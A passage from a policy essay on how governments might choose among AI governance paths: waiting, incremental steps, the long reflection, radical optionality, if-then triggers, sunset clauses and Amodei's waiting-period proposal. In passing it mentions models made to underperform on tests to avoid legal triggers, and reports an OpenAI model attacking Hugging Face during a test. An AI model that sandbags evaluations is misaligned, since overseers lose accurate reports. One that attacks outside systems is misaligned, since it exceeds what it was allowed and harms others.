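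Rinehart adds that regulators already have tools to use in the meantime. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the federal level, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and many cases on algorithmic discrimination. He concedes that flexibility for regulators creates uncertainty for companies, which helps explain why some technology giants ask for federal legislation. On existential risk, he writes only that detection is more important than prevention, without arguing for it there. Detection helps only if there is time to respond, and keeping an option open is useful only if it can still be used when the information arrives.

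Some people who want to wait would still close off some options. *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation*, published in the National Law Review in July 2025, argues that many states lack the capacity to design and enforce complicated technology law, that nobody knows which uses of AI will be transformative, and that early rules might hinder newer and safer designs. It concludes that the federal government should lead, and its full title includes "the case for an AI moratorium", meaning a moratorium on regulation. But a moratorium on state laws is also an early commitment, because it stops legislatures from responding to what they learn while it lasts.

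### Rules aimed at the wrong threat

Shortly after the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, welcomed the vote in *A Moving Target*. He thought a government should not limit its own power to regulate when it might have to act urgently. But he still thought it was too early for comprehensive regulation, and he was more worried that the rules would target the wrong threats. He compared regulators to the British commanders at Singapore, who had heavy artillery ready for an assault from the sea when the Japanese attacked by bicycle from the north.

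His main example is the EU AI Act. Its drafters first focused on deployed systems, then added provisions for general-purpose models at the last minute, with thresholds for the computing power used in training. Developers then began to improve their models by letting them compute for longer while answering, and a training threshold does not count that extra computation.

Leicht admitted that if the US government asked him what it should ideally enact, he would have no strong answer. He would not know whether to regulate models, systems or laboratories, or whether to set rules in advance or create incentives that work afterwards. He also saw no reliable way to find out early. Chip purchases reveal little about the next design, because the same chips can run almost anything. Economic statistics and recorded harms are more informative, but they lag. A fairly small improvement might let AI systems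 contribute to AI research on a large scale, and legislators waiting for growth figures would learn about it too late.

Leicht considers two ways around the problem. The first is to write rules that do not depend on how AI works, such as reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers and outside testing. He supports these but thinks they are too small for the problem. He also thinks it is bad politics to call AI the riskiest thing that has ever happened and then ask for a few minimal provisions. The second is a conditional law, which legislators pass now but which imposes no duties until a trigger occurs. He likes this even less. If the trigger is the judgment of an expert panel, companies cannot plan for it. If it is a score on a test, developers may train for the test or make a model underperform to avoid triggering the law. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does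 nothing for years.

Leicht wants people to use the deliberation to find either criteria for telling when an AI design will last or a conditional rule that politicians would want to pass. He has said what would end the waiting, which many people who ask for more evidence do not. But he gave no date, and by his own account the crucial evidence may come after a government needs it.

### Small, correctable steps

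An older argument against grand decisions recommends small steps rather than waiting. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom compared two ways of making policy. In the first, which textbooks recommended, an official ranks the values at stake, lists all the possible policies, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. Lindblom called this the root method, because the official starts from fundamentals every time. He thought it was impossible for complicated problems, since nobody has enough information or a complete ranking of values. In practice officials use what he called the branch method. They start from the existing policy, compare a few slightly different options, try one, and adjust.

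Lindblom argued that this works better than it sounds. An official who changes a policy slightly can use experience with the old one to predict the effects. If the prediction is wrong, the damage is limited and the next step can repair it. People can also agree on a step when they disagree about its purpose. In Congress, for example, liberals supported extending old-age insurance because they wanted stronger welfare programmes, and conservatives supported it because they hoped to reduce unions' demands for private pensions. And if one agency neglects some consequence, another agency or an interest group will probably raise it.

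For AI, this counts against choosing any path as a whole, whether a halt lasting decades or a race to superintelligence. It also counts against doing nothing, because a government that never takes a step has no results to learn from. But the method works only if each step is small enough to undo, its results come in before the next step is due, and the next problem resembles the last. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humanity will get no second attempt after building the first AI system able to escape its control, muddling through can work only until that system is built.

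### AI as a normal technology

Whether small steps are enough depends largely on how quickly AI changes the world. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the large changes to take decades. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They distinguish the rapid progress in AI methods from the much slower development and adoption of useful applications.

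Some of their evidence comes from an earlier study in which they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Safety is a major reason for the slow adoption of newer methods. A more complicated tool for predicting sepsis, from the software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help predict it.

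Adoption is slow even where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies no matter how fast AI methods improve, because they think benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when laboratories develop it.

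Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect experts to agree on whether AI is a normal technology or a coming superintelligence. They also think a compromise between the two camps is unlikely to work, because containing a superintelligence would mean concentrating control over AI in a few hands, while guarding against abuse by companies and officials would mean spreading AI widely. In their view, governments cannot decide by multiplying harms by their probabilities either, because such probabilities are meaningless for AI risk. They therefore prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, whichever camp is right. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right by funding research on how criminals actually use AI, monitoring its failures, and encouraging joint studies by researchers who disagree.

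Narayanan and Kapoor's general strategy is resilience, the capacity of a society to limit and absorb harm. Most of their recommendations are "no regret" policies that would help regardless of how AI develops, such as protecting the free press, bringing technical expertise into government, and setting up early warning systems. Open models and a variety of competing regulators are more controversial, since they would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

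They are firmer about what governments should avoid. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of people who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open models. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and the costs keep falling. If everyone depended on a few models, a single flaw could affect everyone. By ruling out such limits, they have already chosen, at least for now, a path close to competition under light rules, so their position is less neutral than it may seem.

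In May 2026 they defended this view against the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market but thought that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it responds to harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They warn that such measures tend to grow. Open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to control more and more of what people may build and publish.

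Narayanan and Kapoor also say that slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, because an attacker can do harm without reorganising a company. Here they rely on the balance between attack and defence. Programs that find security flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years. They became mainly defensive tools, but only after a period in which 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of synthetic biology orders.

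### Which of these arguments survive fast progress

Most of these writers published in 2025. Suppose Kokotajlo and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are roughly right, and companies will soon automate AI research.

The prediction of slow economic change had held up by May 2026. American growth was average, unemployment was below five per cent, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But an AI company can use its models in its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt them, and it faces few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their claim that the risks come mainly from deployment also looks weaker after OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face during a test. They could answer that Hugging Face survived and that they already recommend better defences for such companies.

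The same attack shows how waiting can fail to produce evidence. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that European duties to report such incidents have important gaps, and that American state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events. It mentions two more incidents that came to light later, one in May 2026 at RubyGems, which distributes shared software, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. These gaps support Casper and colleagues' argument that governments should act quickly on reporting duties.

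Courts would find it hard to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimated that frontier models were improving as if the computing power used for training grew more than 30-fold a year. If that continued, by the end of a two-year lawsuit the best models would have about 900 times the effective computing power of the one that caused the injury. The victim would still get compensation, but the court's findings about safe design would concern an obsolete product. Lindblom's method has the same weakness, because a legislature that makes one small change a year can't learn step by step if the technology changes fundamentally between steps.

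Fast progress strengthens both halves of Leicht's argument, which makes his position more uncomfortable. Detailed rules go out of date sooner, and waiting for economic statistics becomes more dangerous. Resilience also becomes more urgent, because if open models trail the leading models by only a few months, hospitals will soon need better defences whichever path is chosen. But defences take years of funding and work, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is not known for being good at this. On a fast schedule, their approach may need time that only some form of pacing can provide. They partly allow for this, since they regard testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders longer to prepare.

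The advice that holds up best is to avoid detailed statutes about particular AI designs. Fast progress is no reason to postpone reporting duties, public expertise or defences, and Leicht, Narayanan and Kapoor never wanted to postpone them. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell pointed out that the "normal technology" argument also doesn't count against laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

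### Postponing the choice of humanity's future

The philosophers who want to postpone humanity's long-term choices are thinking of much longer periods. Toby Ord described their plan, which they call the long reflection, in *The Precipice* (2020), as did William MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, defined it as a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

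Ord divides the future into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, in which the risk of extinction or some other permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its potential. Ord does not expect humanity to have settled every question by then, but he thinks people should be sufficiently confident about the broad shape of their aims before taking any bold step that could lock in a large part of the future. His examples of such steps include genetically improving human biology and giving people the freedom to adopt quite new biological forms.

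MacAskill is especially concerned with the settlement of space and with AI that could preserve one group's values forever. He argues that people today are probably making moral mistakes as bad as that of Aristotle, who was highly intelligent and morally committed but thought slavery was justified. Humanity may last for billions of years, and ten thousand years of debate would be a short delay by comparison. MacAskill wants societies to experiment during this period, with free speech and a variety of cultures. He also favours fairly free migration, because people choosing to move to a society is some evidence in its favour.

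Continued deliberation depends on a firm decision made before it begins. If a single state settles the galaxy, or builds an AI that permanently enforces its values, the debate ends for everyone else too. So people first have to decide which steps nobody may take and who will prevent them, and that decision has to hold for centuries. In a passage quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", since people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a thorough lock-in of values.

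Parties to such an agreement would be tempted to break it. Stocker points out in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) that going early may be selfishly rational if the first group to reach the stars gains an enormous prize. Once everyone expects someone to go early, they have even less reason to wait. AI laboratories that would like to slow down face much the same problem. The halt treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has a similar structure, since it would firmly ban one step until people had learned how to take it safely.

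### Hanson's objection and the replies

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objects to the power someone would need to make everybody wait, not to waiting itself. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said he thought it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later.

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Hanson argues that irreversible social change is common. People make many small choices, such as where to live or how many children to have, and these choices tend to shift together. Within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. An authority that wanted to prevent such changes for centuries would have to supervise a great deal of ordinary life, which would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or deflecting an asteroid. Hanson thinks it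 would amount to a world government.

Hanson also doubts that the period would ever end. People who grew up in a static world of discussion might come to see it as ideal, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto the change. In his review of MacAskill's book, Hanson added that a central power strong enough to protect the debate could itself impose one set of values permanently. He complained that MacAskill had not considered that his favoured rules might cause the lock-in they were meant to prevent.

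Ord anticipated part of this, warning in a passage Hanson quotes that a world with a single point of control could increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or locking in bad values. He guesses that the bare minimum of binding international rules would be a better way to existential security. That is a reasonable answer for the phase in which humanity makes itself safe, when the dangers are few and fairly easy to name, but Hanson's objection mainly concerns the centuries that follow.

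A defender of the reflection can narrow the ban to steps that no later generation could undo, such as sending self-replicating probes to other stars. Politics, families and most technology could then keep changing. It is unclear where to draw the line, though, because reversibility depends on how much effort people are willing to make, and with enough effort they could reverse almost anything except extinction. Even a narrow ban might be intrusive, as the draft halt treaty's limits on privately held chips suggest.

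MacAskill defends the long reflection by arguing that leaving things alone is not neutral, because without any restraint, cultural and military competition will decide which values guide the future. The winners may be the societies that fight best or grow fastest. In a passage that appears in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he wrote that if lock-in will occur either way, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values. When the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked whether a long reflection might be dangerous if past moral progress had been luck, MacAskill answered that good arguments do influence people's beliefs, though only weakly, and that the reflection would let this weak influence work before anyone took a drastic step.

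Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much. He is also more willing than MacAskill to accept what competition produces, and suspects that many people who want to limit it are trying to preserve the values of their own time. So the two disagree partly about what would happen and partly about which futures would be good, and more evidence could settle only the first disagreement.

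*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different worry, that people in a protected world might reason badly. It argues that war and commerce punish people who misunderstand the world, and that without growth people would compete for a fixed amount of wealth, using moral arguments as weapons. It recommends reflecting while the economy grows and humanity spreads through space. The essay admits that MacAskill does not clearly rule out growth. But reflecting while humanity settles space would be too late for the decision he most wants to postpone.

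Stocker objects mainly to the order of the phases. He argues that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, which is the kind of momentous change that people were supposed to think about first. As a possible solution, he considers having a computer do the reflecting. All human thinking to date amounts to roughly 10^36 operations, and a planet-sized computer might perform 10^42 every second, so the reflection might take only days. But people would have to build the computer first, and they could make irreversible mistakes along the way. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*, one can conclude that separate stages make little sense, because reducing existential risk and keeping options open conflict throughout.

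### Choices that may not wait

MacAskill himself now doubts there will be time to reflect before some of the largest choices. He and Fin Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research and greatly speeds it up. They calculate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI does about as much cognitive work as people do, overall research effort would grow at close to the AI rate. They think this would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

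Institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century at ten times its actual pace. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum.

A sceptic could say that a superintelligence will either take over, in which case nothing else matters, or be aligned, in which case it can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave many problems to it. But some choices would come up before an aligned superintelligence existed, and some solutions would no longer be available afterwards. An agreement to share power is one of these, presumably because a country that already dominates has little reason to sign. They expect early decisions on several matters:

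- **Control of automated force.** Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might desert them, and AI systems that obey one leader would remove this check. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prevent such a concentration of power in advance, for example by spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries.
- **Permanent commitments.** A regime could store a perfectly loyal AI model and replace its workforce with fresh copies forever. AI could also enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.
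- **The treatment of digital minds.** Governments may have to decide whether AI systems have welfare or rights before anyone knows whether they are conscious. One vote for each running copy, for instance, would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.
- **Resources in space.** The Earth receives only about two-billionths of the Sun's output. A country or company that claimed the rest first could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance without fighting anyone.
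- **World government.** It might arise because one country overtakes all the others or because the great powers agree to it, and with AI to maintain it, its constitution could last for an extremely long time.

This disrupts the sequence Ord and MacAskill proposed, because several of the steps they wanted to leave until last would come up in the most hurried and dangerous years. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start designing institutions for digital rights and for property in space, but not to settle these questions for good now. They also want people to build AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice, so that decision-makers can deliberate faster when the time comes.

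Narayanan and Kapoor would probably consider much of this premature. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff and compare looking beyond the next stage of AI to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that many of the last century's major developments were far from foreseeable in 1925. A law on digital minds could therefore easily rest on a mistaken theory of consciousness. An expiry date like those Dickinson and Frazier recommend would limit the damage from such a law, but it would be much less useful for a rule on launching probes to other stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country may become able to send probes at 99% of the speed of light. Nobody could catch them after launch, so a rule against launching them would have to be in force beforehand and stay in force.

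## The case for first deciding how to decide

Some people think governments should settle now how they will choose a path for AI, even if they are not ready to choose one. Legislators would decide which officials may intervene in AI development, what evidence would oblige them to act, and when they must revisit the question. A halt, pacing, a state-led project and competition would all remain possible.

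### Choices that are easy to correct

Collingridge gave the rationale for this approach when he proposed a solution to his own dilemma. He advised decision-makers to rely less on forecasts and to prefer choices whose errors they could discover quickly and correct easily.

A ministry that needs more electricity might build either one large power station over ten years or ten small ones in succession. The large station is cheaper per unit of power if the demand forecast is right. But if demand falls short, the ministry finds out after spending nearly all the money, whereas it could stop building small stations after the third. Collingridge would often accept the higher unit price to be able to stop. In a later book, *The Management of Scale* (1992), he listed features that make a technology hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special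 infrastructure. The data centres that train frontier models have several of these features.

Collingridge's remedy favors different paths depending on how dangerous AI is. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, building it is the worst possible choice by his standard, because people would discover the error late and could not correct it. A halt would do better, provided governments could still lift it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most mistakes with AI are correctable and a long halt would do more harm. So people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about which choice is correctable, even if they all accept his principle.

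### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), both at the Institute for Law & AI, apply a similar principle to AI law in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while rapidly building the ability to regulate well if that proves necessary. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the idea as a third way between regulating and not regulating.

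The version that LawAI announced in April 2026 has four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society can best handle them.
- A technology with that much impact and with military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
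- The necessary institutions take years to build, so society cannot wait until the capabilities exist.

In an earlier preview, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible governance. People who expect a catastrophe can accept the four assumptions that remain. But optimism still affects the argument, because Winter and Bullock prefer to start from the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run.

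They reject leaving AI to the market, though they sympathise with some of the reasons for it. They think the overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But hardly anybody would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might have military uses of similar importance. Governments will therefore regulate AI sooner or later, and officials who have not prepared are more likely to regulate it harshly or incompetently.

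Winter and Bullock also reject the strict precautionary principle, under which a developer would have to prove a system harmless before building it. They argue that regulation can do more harm than the danger it addresses. They don't think the risk of extinction settles the matter either, since authoritarian states would continue the research and powerful AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic. They are nearly as sceptical of regulators who try to predict how a technology will develop. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete.

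Most of their measures would give officials information or expertise. Companies would report test results and security arrangements to a federal agency, publish whatever was not sensitive, and later admit auditors. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Employees could warn an agency about a serious danger even when their employer had broken no law. California's SB 53 already protects some such warnings, but only when they come from employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Governments would also test frontier models, set voluntary standards for protecting them from theft, and recruit many more experts, perhaps including a reserve corps of industry specialists to call on in an emergency.

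Winter and Bullock want regulators, not legislators, to define which models count as frontier models. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. California would have needed a new statute to change the $100 million threshold, while a regulator could have updated it much faster.

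They call the programme radical because of how much they would spend on it. They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would still be worth many times the money spent on it. This reasoning makes almost any harmless measure look worthwhile, so it gives officials little help in deciding which to do first.

Powers that a government never uses can still do economic harm. AEI, the free-market institute that published Rinehart's article, calls optionality a double-edged sword because legislators' option to regulate discourages companies from investing. A moratorium on state AI laws would give companies more certainty but legislators less flexibility. This objection is weak against a duty to send an occasional email, but stronger against a reserve power to block a finished model, because investors would have to allow for the chance that an agency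 might use it.

Winter and Bullock decline to recommend the strongest such power, broader emergency authority for the executive, because a government could use it against its opponents. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which, in their view, officials appeared to abuse wartime powers to punish the company for lawful positions it had taken in a contract negotiation. The concern is serious, but without broader authority, well-informed officials who found an imminent danger might still have to ask Congress for the power to stop it. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023.

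### From a test result to a response

An if-then commitment could fill part of this gap. It is a conditional promise or rule that requires a specified response once a specified trigger occurs. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares the early versions that AI companies wrote for themselves to the rough first release of a product. Good methods of measuring AI risk might take decades to mature, he argues, and companies can learn faster by trying imperfect rules and revising them. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

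Google DeepMind's framework of 2024 included a capability that can serve as an example, the full automation of opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with weak security. With invented numbers, a commitment about it might work as follows:

1. The company describes the harm, for instance a model that lets an unskilled criminal attack hundreds of small firms at once.
2. It builds a test with 20 simulated office networks and sets the trigger at 5 successful break-ins, well below the level it considers dangerous, because testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do.
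3. It fixes the response in advance: better protection of the model against theft, filters on dangerous requests, and no general release until outside experts have failed to defeat the filters.
4. A new model breaks into 7 networks. The company must now respond, whether or not anyone has yet seen a real attack.
5. If the safeguards are ready, it releases the model. If they are not, it delays the release and, if the model is dangerous even inside the company, its further development.

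Results are rarely so clear in practice. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "level 3" protections to Claude Opus 4, mainly because of the risk that someone might use it to make biological or chemical weapons. The company acted because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that the model had done so. The commitment did produce a response, but only after people had judged how much doubt was tolerable.

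Karnofsky acknowledges that governments cannot simply copy this method. A company can revise its policy whenever it likes, but every change to a statute means a new political fight, and agencies are difficult to abolish. He suggests that legislators require companies to have risk policies with certain features, such as outside audits, but leave the details to the companies. Governments could also set up expert institutes without enforcement powers at first, then strengthen or weaken them depending partly on how credible they prove.

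### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

Triggers depend on events, and sometimes no event occurs that forces anybody to reconsider a decision. A sunset clause solves this by ending a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so the people who want to keep the law need a majority, rather than those who want to repeal it. A review clause is weaker because it only requires an official or agency to examine the law and report by a set date, and the law stays in force unless somebody acts on the report.

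Sunset clauses have a mixed record in the United States. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, then let the ban expire. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, it gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent. In both cases, Congress had to decide whether to keep the law, but the clause could not make it decide on the evidence. By 2005, officials had also grown used to the surveillance powers and wanted to keep them.

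The EU AI Act requires reviews and allows its annexes to be updated. Winter and Bullock think these provisions help but do not extend to the Act's central definitions. For example, the Act regulates models instead of the companies that make them, and it is often unclear whether a modified model is legally a new one. A regulator cannot fix this in a review because the legislature wrote the focus on models into the statute.

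People usually propose sunset clauses for restrictions, but they could also set a time limit on waiting. For example, a legislature could allow competition under light rules until the end of 2027, with a specified pacing regime to begin then unless it voted otherwise. Opponents of pacing would have to win a vote to keep the light rules, which would probably make such a law harder to pass than one with an ordinary expiry date.

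### Planning a change of course

Expiry dates and single triggers don't specify what a government should do next. Dutch water planners have a method for planning those next steps, which Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* for the Rhine delta, where nobody knows how fast the sea will rise or how much fresh water people will need.

For each possible measure, planners ask under what conditions it would stop working. Suppose a higher dike protects a city until the sea has risen by 40 centimetres. That might happen in 2050 if the climate warms quickly and in 2080 if it warms slowly, so the planners decide to switch measures at a given sea level rather than in a given year. They then work out which other measures, such as a storm barrier, the city could still adopt at that point, and which it would have ruled out by building on the land they need.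 They draw the results like a metro map, where the lines are measures, the interchanges are switching points, and any route across the map is a pathway.

The planners also choose which quantities to monitor, called signposts, and a trigger value for each. A barrier might take 20 years to build, so work on it has to start long before the dike fails, perhaps when the sea has risen by 25 centimetres. Some actions, such as reserving land for the barrier, have to begin at once to keep a later route open. London has a comparable plan for the Thames estuary. In 2023, after a review, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising some of the defences upriver of the Thames Barrier to 2050, 15 years earlier than before.

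A similar map for AI would show which paths a country can still reach from the one it is on. It can switch from competition to pacing fairly easily if officials know who is training which models. It can switch to a halt only if inspectors can find the chips, and Scher and colleagues expect this to become harder every year as algorithms improve. A register of chips would therefore be like reserving land for a barrier. It would be useful if a halt became necessary, and creating it would be easier than finding the chips later.

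No instrument measures the danger from AI the way a gauge on a pier measures sea level, which changes slowly and does not respond to being measured.

### How the Montreal Protocol changes its own limits

An agreement between countries is harder to revise than a national plan, because each new treaty usually needs ratification by every state that is to be bound by it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, contains a way around this. Its parties first agreed to cut production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by half over about a decade. They also agreed on a procedure for adjusting the cuts:

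1. Expert panels assess the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years.
2. A party proposes a new schedule, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
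4. The new schedule ordinarily takes effect six months after formal notice. It binds every party, including any that voted against it, and nobody has to ratify it.

The parties soon used the procedure. In 1990 they decided to end the use of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. The procedure covers only substances that the treaty already controls. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

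A treaty on AI could copy this. Its parties might set a ceiling on the computing power used for training and let a qualified majority lower it as algorithms become more efficient, or raise it if safety research succeeds. But the parties to the Montreal Protocol had already agreed to reduce certain chemicals, and left open only how much and how soon. The precedent is therefore useful to people who have chosen pacing or a halt and want to adjust the pace, but much less useful to governments that have not yet agreed whether AI development should slow down at all.

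### Amodei's waiting period

The proposal that Dario Amodei published on 30 November 2026 would combine several of these instruments in national law. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A "qualified agency" could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next, and to keep the automation of AI research from accelerating out of control.

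The plan also includes an if-then rule. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the law would allow a model's training or deployment to be blocked if its capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. Amodei wants federal law to set only a minimum, so that states could be stricter.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait does not apply to alignment, security and safety work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company may lengthen the wait later. Amodei describes such voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time.

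Lifland estimated that a fixed wait would do little to delay the automation of AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers could keep using the best AI model already in service, which would be only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". If these estimates are roughly right, the power to extend the wait matters more than its basic length, and the outcome will depend on what evidence would lead the agency to extend it.

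That power also attracted the sharpest criticism. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it. Le Pogam also expects large laboratories to shape rules that only they can afford to follow. Winter and Bullock answer the same objection by saying that legislatures must supervise the regulators and that weak regulators do not protect against bad regulation. Their answer is reasonable for agencies that collect reports, but an agency that could hold back a large company's most valuable product would face much heavier pressure, both from the company and from politicians who favour or dislike it.

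### Triggers set too late

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time for the response. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at level $C$ on some scale, doubles every $d$ months, and calls for safeguards that take $L$ months to prepare. The trigger then has to be no higher than

$$T = C \cdot 2^{-L/d}.$$

If a capability doubles every four months and the safeguards take a year to prepare, the capability will double three times during that year, so the trigger for starting work must be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the capability doubles every three months instead, the same trigger leaves only nine months for a year's work, and it should have been set at one-sixteenth.

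A planner on the Thames can make a similar mistake and still have years to recover. An AI regulator, to be safe, would have to set the trigger at a level where models are plainly not yet dangerous. Companies would then say, correctly, that nobody had come to harm and that the rule was stopping a useful product. The regulator could reduce the problem by preparing the safeguards before the trigger is reached, which shortens $L$. This is one of the better arguments for Winter and Bullock's programme, since trained staff and secure ways of sharing information are among the things that take longest to arrange.

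### Triggers that people dispute or avoid

Somebody has to decide whether the trigger has occurred, and the arrangement can fail if the wrong person is chosen. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts whenever the budget deficit exceeded a yearly target. The Supreme Court struck down the mechanism in 1986 because it gave the decisive role to the Comptroller General, an official whom Congress could remove. Congress repaired the mechanism in 1987 but also relaxed the targets. When very large cuts came due in 1990, Congress replaced the system.

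Accountants could calculate the deficit, but AI companies largely run their own tests and write the reports on them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for California's SB 53, separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, prepare one document for the law and another that it actually uses. He supports compulsory risk assessments and audits but doubts they will be effective unless someone outside the company can judge whether they are good enough.

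Anthropic's 14-day wait has a related weakness. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside the company can check when a training run was due to begin or when it began. Anthropic also decides what counts as capabilities research, which has to wait, and what counts as safety research, which does not. The same people and models often do both. Evaluators inside the company could check some of this, and Anthropic has begun to let them in.

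Even when a company admits it has reached a threshold, its response may be fairly open-ended. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, Constantin reported. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A few weeks later the company announced the 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. These were real sacrifices in a close race. But Anthropic chose the length of both delays itself, and it will also decide when it is satisfied enough to resume.

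### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

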